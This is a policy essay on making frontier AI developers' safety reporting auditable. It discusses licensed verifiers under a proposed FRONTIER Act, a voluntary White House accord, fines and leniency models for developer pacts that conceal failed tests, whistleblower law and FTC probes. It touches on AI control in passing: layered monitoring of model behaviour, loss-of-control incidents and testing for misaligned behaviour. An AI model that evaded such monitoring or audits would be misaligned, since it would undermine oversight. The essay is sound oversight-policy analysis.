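| Main question | Does the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are its framework and safeguards good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk? |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy within 30 days | The developer and the under secretary at the same time; the developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days |

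The yearly audit has the same weakness as the state laws, because a developer with a vague framework can pass easily. The six-monthly assessment is much better suited to finding concealment. Birch could not edit the report before the government saw it. The verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access, and its lead partner would have to certify that the report omits no material information. If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the verifier would have to report that within seven days. The under secretary could also order a new assessment to reproduce a finding, which amounts to a back-check.

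A single official, the under secretary, would receive the reports on every very large developer and could notice that all four had dropped the log test. But the bill doesn't require the under secretary to look for this, and each verifier chooses its own methods, so the reports may be hard to compare. The under secretary could make them easier to compare by requiring every verifier to fill in the same grid of tests.

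To get a licence, a verifier must submit a plan covering its methods, subcontractors and staff qualifications. The under secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry, after considering the applicant's sources of funding. The under secretary must revoke the licence in six situations, for instance if the verifier loses its independence or its methods become obsolete. A verifier also loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out not to be safe enough, unless it identified the problem and the developer failed to act on its advice. This exception rewards candour, but it also rewards a verifier for protecting itself by listing every conceivable weakness in each report, which would make the important ones hard to find.

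The bill relies almost entirely on the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers honest. It forbids them to knowingly make material misrepresentations but sets no fine for doing so. People harmed by a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. There is a case for this immunity, since few small evaluation groups could get insurance against a disaster caused by a company a thousand times their size. But it leaves the regulator dependent on revoking licences, which may be too drastic a penalty to use. Andersen's collapse in 2002 left only four large accounting firms, and regulators have been wary of destroying another. If only three verifiers have licences, revoking one licence could leave a developer with no one to check it. Smaller penalties would be more credible, such as a fine, a ban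 on taking new clients, or a second team on every audit for a year.

Some of the bill's drafting needs repair, because one clause gives the under secretary only a redacted copy of the yearly audit report, while another requires the developer to submit an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. The July text requires continuing assessment and access to records, staff and systems. It does not require verifiers to work inside the company, though Rubio-Licht, citing Politico, describes the bill as requiring embedded evaluators.

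The bill is stricter than the state laws in one respect. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if nobody gets hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours.

Congress has shown little urgency. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the last action listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

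OpenAI supports the bill, but some in the industry dislike licensed verifiers. An earlier draft law from June, the Great American AI Act, would have had the federal testing centre license them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about that draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

States may object for the opposite reason. The office of Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, presents it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning audits, transparency or incident reports on catastrophic risk. It would probably block the testing standards that California recommended in November. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue for penalties, but if the under secretary licensed weak verifiers, no state could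 set up a stricter system.

### The White House Accord

Since Congress has not acted, the only national commitment to outside audits is a voluntary one. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

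1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

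This structure is sensible, and banks use something similar, but it covers one company at a time. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and those meetings need the same safeguards as any standards body run by developers.

On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The wording for the board committees is softer. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

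Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the standards. A company could use that month well by asking its auditor what the standards should cover. It could also write the standards to leave out whatever the auditor had already found. The standards are internal, so each company decides how demanding they are.

The Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*), so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the criticism is correct. The Accord would not clearly forbid a company from hiring the consultants who designed its controls to assess them.

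A company also doesn't have to finish the audit by any date, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Birch could hire an auditor on 31 December, argue about access until the summer and still have kept its promise. The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. That risk could matter to companies that depend on government contracts and permits, but an auditor can't rely on it.

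Accreditation could fill part of the gap without a new law. An accreditation body checks whether an audit firm has competent staff, sound methods and protection against conflicts of interest, and rechecks periodically. International standards exist for testing laboratories and, since 2025, for firms that certify how companies manage AI. Signatories could agree to hire only accredited auditors. Unlike a licence, accreditation usually doesn't give a firm legal permission to work, so a firm that loses it can still audit clients who don't require it.

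Accreditation also tends to measure what is easy to measure. An accreditor can confirm that a firm has a procedure for sampling records, but would need access to Birch's files to see whether the firm sampled the right ones. Desai notes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills and that neither group can automatically assess everything. The American accountants' association and the certifier AIUC recently combined a standard review of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. That is a reasonable start for business software, but investigating why four companies dropped the same test would require much more.

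### When the government controls the testers

If developers can't be trusted to run the body, the obvious alternative is the government. Its testers would have no clients to please, and they could test every developer's models the same way. In the United States, a federal agency does roughly this for car safety, crashing cars into walls and publishing the results.

The government has an AI testing centre, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its recent history is discouraging. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped releasing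 reports on the safety of AI systems. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

Two unnamed former officials also told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre.

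Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs. None of the reports identifies an altered finding, and a centre with this much turnover might stop publishing for lack of staff. But outsiders can't check either explanation while the results stay unpublished. Kratsios also attended the December meeting about the Accord's deadlines. An official who wants the voluntary pledges to look successful has a reason to dislike a test result showing that a signatory's controls don't work.

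Bills to give the centre a legal basis would solve only part of this. A House committee advanced one in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes related text under which the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but a director who depends on the Secretary could still face pressure over an awkward report. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem, since it has the Secretary appoint the under secretary who grants and revokes licences and sets no fixed term for that official.

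American constitutional law limits how far Congress can protect officials, including the PCAOB's members, from dismissal. Congress can more easily protect what they publish. A law could require the body to publish each inspection report within 60 days, noting any redactions and naming the official who approved them. It could also require ministers to put any instruction to the body in writing, and the body to publish it. The president might still dismiss the director, but the public would know which report had come out just before the dismissal.

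Developers and politicians both have reasons to keep quiet, though usually about different things, so it helps if neither can block a finding alone. The PCAOB model is the best starting point. Under it, a government agency approves rules, and a separate board inspects auditors and publishes its findings. Developers should advise the board but have no vote on standards, licences or discipline. A second inspector outside the executive branch could check the board. The FRONTIER Act gives a small part of this role to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and would report every year on whether verifiers were independent enough and whether there were enough of them.

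### Too few people to license

The supply of auditors will limit any of these designs. Suppose each of the Accord's six companies needs four teams, covering cyberattacks, biological risks, misaligned behaviour and company records, and each team has six people, like Apollo's at OpenAI. That would take 144 of the few hundred people who were working full-time on outside evaluations in January. If a second group repeats a fifth of the work, it would need about 29 more. The oversight body would also have to recruit its inspectors from the same pool, leaving fewer people to do the audits.

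A body with too few inspectors can give people false confidence, because they will assume that it is supervising auditors properly. Germany's private accounting panel, for example, reportedly had one employee working on Wirecard before the company collapsed in 2020.

The body could license each specialist for one kind of work, which would make better use of the people available. An accountant who has never trained a model can still trace an invoice for computing time or find a missing email, and there are many thousands of accountants. A biologist can judge a test for dangerous chemistry or disease without knowing how to audit a board. A lead auditor would answer for the whole report. The FRONTIER Act allows verifiers to subcontract in this way and keeps them fully responsible for the result. The body could also grant provisional licences that expire after two years, so that new groups can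 learn the work without permanently lowering the standard.

Drafters should not let a shortage of auditors delay audits indefinitely. Under the FRONTIER Act, existing very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after the under secretary first licenses one with room for a client. The duty never begins if the under secretary never licenses one, so a slow, underfunded or unwilling official could prevent the most important audit in the law by doing nothing. Congress could close this gap by setting a fixed starting date and requiring a government team to do the first assessments if no private verifier is ready.

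## Using penalties, leniency and whistleblowers to break concealment

Even a well-supervised auditor will miss things, so Birch may decide that hiding a failed test is worth the risk. That decision depends on how much Birch gains from silence, how likely somebody is to find out, and how much it would then lose.

### How large a penalty has to be

Call the gain G, the chance of detection *p* and the penalty F. Hiding the test stops paying when

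*p* × F > G

Suppose staying silent about the log test saves Birch $200 million in sales, and the chance of detection is 15%. To deter silence, the penalty F must exceed $200 million ÷ 0.15, or about $1.33 billion. F covers everything Birch would lose if caught, including customers who leave, so the fine itself can be somewhat smaller.

Birch is more likely to be caught if it is part of a pact, because its partners know about the concealment. Suppose a regulator offers leniency, meaning reduced or cancelled penalties for the first member of a secret agreement to report it. Birch thinks there is a 10% chance that Alder, Cedar or Dogwood will accept the offer. If this risk is independent of the existing 15% chance of detection, Birch has a 76.5% chance (0.85 × 0.9) of escaping both. The combined chance of detection is therefore 23.5%, and the penalty needed to deter Birch falls to about $851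 million. A $1 billion penalty would deter Birch only after the offer, which raises the penalty's expected cost from $150 million to $235 million.

The maximum fines in the main AI laws differ widely. The figures below come from the statutes, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* and European Commission's *Article 101*. The last column assumes a developer with annual revenue of $68 billion, Anthropic's rate for the third quarter of 2026.

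| | Maximum fine | Who can seek or impose it | Chance of detection at which one maximum fine cancels a $200 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | California's attorney general | None; the gain is 200 times the fine |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | New York's attorney general | None |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | About 10% |

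Under SB 53, Birch would profit even if it were certain to be caught. The attorney general would have to prove more than 1,300 separate violations for the fines to reach $1.33 billion, and the Act has no rule for counting them. Earlier versions of both state laws had higher maximum fines. California cut its maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives New York's original limits as $10 million and $30 million. Those fines would also have been far too small to deter Birch.

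The European fine of 3% of turnover reaches $1.33 billion only if a company earns more than about $44 billion a year, so it is large enough only for the biggest developers. A developer funded by investors could have as much to hide and face a fine of €15 million. The Commission must also keep fines proportionate to the gravity and duration of the infringement, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel them. However, the Commission can fine a developer for negligence as well as intent, and for giving it incomplete or misleading information, so an incomplete answer from Birch to a formal request about the log test would itself be an infringement.

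Small fines have some value because a lawsuit lets the attorney general demand internal documents, and customers may care more about the verdict than the amount. Very large fines can discourage testing, since a company afraid of losing $1 billion over a test result may stop running the test. The law can avoid this by penalizing developers heavily for hiding a result but not for getting a bad one. Deliberate concealment should also carry a much larger fine than a late report. SB 53 already excuses false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so an attorney general usually needs evidence of what the managers knew.

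All three laws impose fines on the company, although a manager usually makes the decision. Alder's manager may get a bonus for a successful launch and leave before the company is fined. Making the executive who certifies a registry entry personally liable if they know it is false would help, and it would not burden honest companies.

### Why a pact holds, and how an offer of leniency weakens it

A developer in a pact faces the same choice at every release: keep quiet with the others, or publish and win the customers who care about safety. Economists model this as a repeated game. The usual version assumes that once one member breaks ranks, the others stop cooperating for good. The pact can then hold only if, for each member,

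δ ≥ (d − c) / (d − n)

- *c* is the member's profit per period while everybody stays silent.
- *d* is its profit in the one period when it publishes and the others don't.
- *n* is its profit per period after the pact has collapsed and everybody publishes.
- δ (delta) is the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. It lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient companies.

The pact is tempting to join if *c* is larger than *n*, and tempting to betray if *d* is larger than *c*. A member that stays silent forever earns *c* + δ*c* + δ²*c* + …, which equals *c* ÷ (1 − δ). A member that betrays the pact earns *d* once and *n* from then on, for a total of *d* + δ*n* ÷ (1 − δ). Silence is at least as good if the first total is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to the condition above.

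In a hypothetical example, a period is the six months between releases, and Cedar earns $100 million from safety-conscious customers while everyone stays silent and $60 million after the pact collapses. If Cedar broke the pact by publishing, it would win $200 million of business but expose its own part in the pact and incur a $40 million fine, so *d* is $160 million. The condition for staying silent is then δ ≥ 60 ÷ 100, or 0.6. If Cedar's δ is 0.7, it stays in the pact.

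Leniency changes two of these numbers. Cedar no longer pays the fine if it confesses first, so *d* rises to $200 million and the threshold to 100 ÷ 140, or about 0.71. Somebody else might also confess before Cedar does. If that risk costs Cedar an expected $10 million per period, *c* falls to $90 million and the threshold rises to 110 ÷ 140, or about 0.79. Cedar should now leave the pact, even though its customers and its patience haven't changed.

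The condition also roughly indicates which pacts are fragile. Members have less reason to be patient if they expect a law to force disclosure next year, or if a rival might overtake them before the next release. The developer with the best test results usually has the largest *d*, so a regulator hoping for a confession should approach it first. But meeting the condition only makes a pact possible, since companies with good reason to collude may never discuss it.

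### What leniency has done to cartels

The effect of leniency on real cartels is hard to measure because undiscovered cartels can't be counted. A fall in discoveries could mean fewer cartels or better concealment. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, addressed this problem by looking at the timing of discoveries. Discoveries should jump soon after leniency begins if it improves detection, and later fall below their old level if it also deters new cartels.

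Miller tested this on all American cartel indictments and similar charges over 20 years, a period that included a 1993 reform making leniency much more generous. The results were consistent with better detection and deterrence. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one reform in one country, and something else may have changed in the same years.

Later in 2009, a study by Steffen Brenner found no evidence that the EU's first leniency programme, introduced in 1996, had made collusion harder. The data covered 1990 to 2003, so they include very little from after 2002, when the EU revised the programme to guarantee full immunity to the first company to reveal a cartel. Leniency may need to be generous and predictable to work. In laboratory experiments, it generally makes people less likely to form cartels, though in some experiments the cartels that do form charge higher prices.

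A leniency programme can also undermine itself if the authority assigns all its investigators to confessions, because companies confess out of fear of being discovered. In Birch's case, suppose the chance that an auditor or regulator finds the missing test falls from 15% to 5% because everyone is waiting for a confession. With a 10% chance of a confession, the total chance of exposure is 14.5%, slightly lower than before leniency existed.

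Both of the European car cartels came to light when the same corporate group, Daimler (now Mercedes-Benz), confessed in exchange for leniency. Nobody knows whether either would have surfaced otherwise. A company that confesses to one cartel has good reason to search its files for others, because it has already paid for the lawyers and its former partners may be searching too. American prosecutors encourage this by reducing a company's penalty for one cartel if it reports a second.

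Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* discusses economists' proposals to go beyond leniency and pay a reward to the first cartel member or manager who brings hard information about an undetected cartel. Rewards and leniency both need limits, because members of a pact can threaten to confess as a way to punish anyone who strays from it. Restricting the benefit to the first informant reduces this danger. Requiring documents also makes it harder for a developer to invent a pact to hurt its rivals.

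### When there is nothing to forgive

Leniency cancels a penalty, so it is worthless to a company that faces none. This is a problem for safety information because a developer may lawfully omit many failed tests. If Alder acts alone and its safety framework never mentions the log test, leniency gives Alder little reason to come forward.

A pact to keep quiet can be illegal even when each member could lawfully have kept quiet on its own, as in the recycling cartel. A developer could therefore confess its part in a pact to competition authorities in Brussels or London and hope for immunity from a fine.

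A developer that confessed to a pact about safety reports would get much less leniency in the United States than in the European Union. The Justice Department's leniency policy covers criminal antitrust violations, mainly price-fixing, bid-rigging and dividing up markets. Prosecutors would more likely treat such a pact as a civil matter, if they thought it illegal at all. A company with a leniency agreement from the department can also limit what it owes in private lawsuits to actual damages. Without one, a developer that confessed in Brussels could give American customers the evidence to sue for triple damages.

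Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act offers leniency. A legislature could add it to a disclosure law in a few steps:

1. Add a question to the standard form for test results, asking whether the developer discussed the reporting of any test with another developer. Members of a pact then have to lie on the form.
2. Cancel the fine for the first developer to reveal a pact, if it does so before a regulator or auditor has asked about it. Give later confessors a smaller discount.
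3. Require the confessor to hand over its messages, correct its public entries and cooperate until the case ends. It may have to go on attending meetings for a few weeks so that the others don't start deleting files.
4. Extend the protection to other regulators and private lawsuits, so that a confession in one place doesn't become a trap in another.
5. Exclude companies that forced others to join, and don't forgive any injury that the hidden flaw caused.

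The second step needs a clear record of when the auditor first asked. Otherwise Dogwood could wait until the auditor requests the messages from March, confess that evening and claim to have volunteered.

None of this helps with parallel silence, where each developer conceals on its own and has no partner to betray. Reducing penalties for developers that correct their own omissions is still useful, but it doesn't create a race to confess first. For a company that acted alone, the threat of exposure has to come from auditors or its own staff.

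### Who may report, and to whom

Staff can reveal what their company won't admit, but they risk their careers. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although nearly $2 million of equity was at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount the case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) and point out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of law, while many of the most serious AI risks aren't illegal.

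SB 53 and a federal bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), are both attempts to fill this gap. The federal bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025. In June 2026 senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The comparison below draws on the text of SB 53 and on an analysis of the whistleblower bill, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026).

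| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers | Failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a violation of federal law connected with AI |
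| To whom | The attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues | The attorney general, regulators, police, Congress, and managers or colleagues with authority to act |
| What a victim of retaliation can get | Court orders against the retaliation, and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages |
| Payment for information | None | None |

SB 53 has some good whistleblower protections. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers see the reports each quarter, except any that accuse them.

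Its coverage is narrow, however, because the legislature removed contractors before passing the Act, and a danger counts only if it reaches the Act's high threshold for catastrophe. The engineer at Birch who knows about the rivals' promise to drop the log test may not be covered. If Birch's framework never mentions the test, the omission may not violate SB 53, and the engineer would struggle to show that the missing paragraph endangers 50 people. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of other violations too, so the engineer might be safe in reporting an antitrust violation to the state, but shouldn't need to know competition law before deciding whether to speak.

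The federal bill would probably protect this engineer better, since a pact about AI safety reports could violate federal law. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but criticise its use of the word "appropriately" to describe how a company responds. A company could argue that any response, however superficial, was appropriate, and the employee would then have to prove both that the danger was real and that the response was inadequate. Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws, which currently contain most of the disclosure duties.

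The most important gap for audits is that neither text lists outside auditors among the people an employee may safely tell. An engineer is protected when reporting to the attorney general but perhaps not when answering an auditor's questions. Auditors' own staff have a similar problem. The federal bill does not protect someone at METR or Apollo Research from the developer whose conduct they report, because they do not work for that developer. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Drafters should adopt this extension and add outside auditors to the list of people to whom employees may safely report.

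They also propose presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the company proves otherwise. Their suggestions to protect unvested equity and visa status fit the industry particularly well, because unvested equity can be worth more than an employee's salary and an engineer who loses a job may also have to leave the country.

### Whether to pay whistleblowers

Whistleblower protections at best restore what an employee had before speaking up. Governments could also pay for information, as the United States already does for some kinds of fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and usually receive 15–30% of the money recovered.

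The best-known evidence comes from Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, who studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases in which outsiders or staff brought the fraud to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In healthcare, where the False Claims Act often applies because the government is a major customer, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference may not be entirely due to the Act's financial rewards, since healthcare fraud may be easier for staff to recognise. But whistleblowers had a lot to lose, since 82% of those whose names became public were dismissed, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

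Whistleblower rewards paid as a share of fines can't do much while fines stay low. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum fine would be $300,000, a small fraction of what Kokotajlo put at risk. Ten percent of an $851 million penalty would be $85 million, which might persuade almost anyone to come forward. To make these rewards effective, a legislature would have to raise the fines, or set a minimum reward and fund it from another source.

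Large rewards can attract people who exaggerate, or who let the damage grow to increase their reward. They can also tempt employees to skip an internal channel that would have fixed the problem quickly. The law could pay less to those who waited without good reason and nothing to those who planned the concealment. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the government within a few months, the law could also treat the internal report's date as the date of the government report. False claims are less of a worry if the government pays only when a case succeeds.

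### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain what they had done.

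The researchers disagree. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote in the letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly.

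Both sides may be partly right. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who annoy it. The messages and the policy aren't public, so outsiders can't establish either that the three safety researchers broke the rules or that their dismissals were retaliation.

SB 53 might not settle the dispute even if the facts came out. All three may have been covered employees, but conversations with METR or another developer are not on the Act's list of protected disclosures. A court would first have to decide whether any of them had also told a manager or an authority about a danger or violation the Act covers. Only then would OpenAI have to prove it had independent reasons.

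The audit contract can provide some of the protection that the law lacks. It could state that answering the auditor's questions never breaches confidentiality, and that the auditor alone is responsible for keeping the answers secret. It could also require the company to show the arbitrator its evidence before disciplining anyone over contact with the auditor. A company with a real leak could still act within days. An employee deciding whether to mention the log test would know that somebody outside the company would review any punishment.

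### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

An investigator with legal powers can compel companies to provide evidence instead of waiting for volunteers. In September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, places the inquiry amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. The agency had begun the inquiry that summer and had subpoenaed both companies by 15 October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

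Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that each demand runs to 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received such demands, but did not name them. It also said more organisations would receive demands later. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of a violation or said it suspects them of coordinating.

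The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so marketing documents matter as much as test results. Alder would be vulnerable because it claims that its model respects operators' restrictions. Birch, which left the test out, would have a better defence because the FTC can challenge a misleading statement more easily than an omission. The agency can also act against unfair methods of competition, and has used this power against companies that merely invited a rival to collude.

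The FTC's greatest advantage over an auditor is that it can send the same questions to several developers at once and compare the answers. If it asked Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood when they decided to omit the log test, each would have to answer without knowing what the other three had said. Lying in response to such a demand is also much riskier for a company than giving an auditor a vague answer.

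The FTC's power to punish is weaker. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek large penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. These orders can last 20 years and often require regular outside assessments, so an FTC case could in effect impose an audit on a developer that had refused one.

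Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi writes that the administration's focus on the company appears to confirm this. Another possibility is that the FTC started with the two companies that had recently disclosed incidents. If so, it should move on quickly to developers that disclosed nothing, because investigating only companies that disclose incidents would give other developers a reason to keep quiet. Publishing the criteria for choosing targets would make it easier to detect bias against a particular company or against those that disclose.

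### Losing the government as a customer

Governments can also refuse to buy from a company that conceals information. American agencies can debar a contractor, which excludes it from new federal contracts, normally for up to three years. Suppose Birch earns $160 million a year in profit from government work. Losing that work for three years would cost it $480 million. Together with a fine of $371 million, this makes up the $851 million needed to deter Birch when its partners might confess.

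The rules allow debarment to protect the government but not to punish the contractor, so an agency would have to argue that it can't trust Birch's statements about its own products. The threat may also lack credibility, because if only four companies sell the best models, the government will hesitate to cut off one of them, and debarring all four for the same pact would leave it without a supplier of those models. An official could also use debarment against a company whose politics the president dislikes. A smaller sanction, such as no new contracts until an outside auditor confirms that the company has corrected its reports, would be easier to carry out and harder to abuse.

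Contracts are probably more useful for creating a duty in the first place. Companies that bid for many fixed-price federal contracts already have to certify that they set their prices without consulting competitors. An agency could similarly ask AI developers to certify that they have disclosed the results of certain tests and have not agreed with any competitor to withhold them. A developer that signed while withholding results would then be making a false statement to a customer, even if its silence had been lawful before. If Birch knowingly signed a false certificate to win a contract, the False Claims Act could make it liable for three times the government's losses, and the engineer who reported it could receive a share.

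Contracts can also enable concealment. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. An agency that wanted a failed test kept secret, perhaps for good military reasons, could write a secrecy clause into the contract and override California's disclosure rules. A federal disclosure law should therefore require the agency to send any such clause, and the reasons for it, to an inspector with the necessary security clearance.
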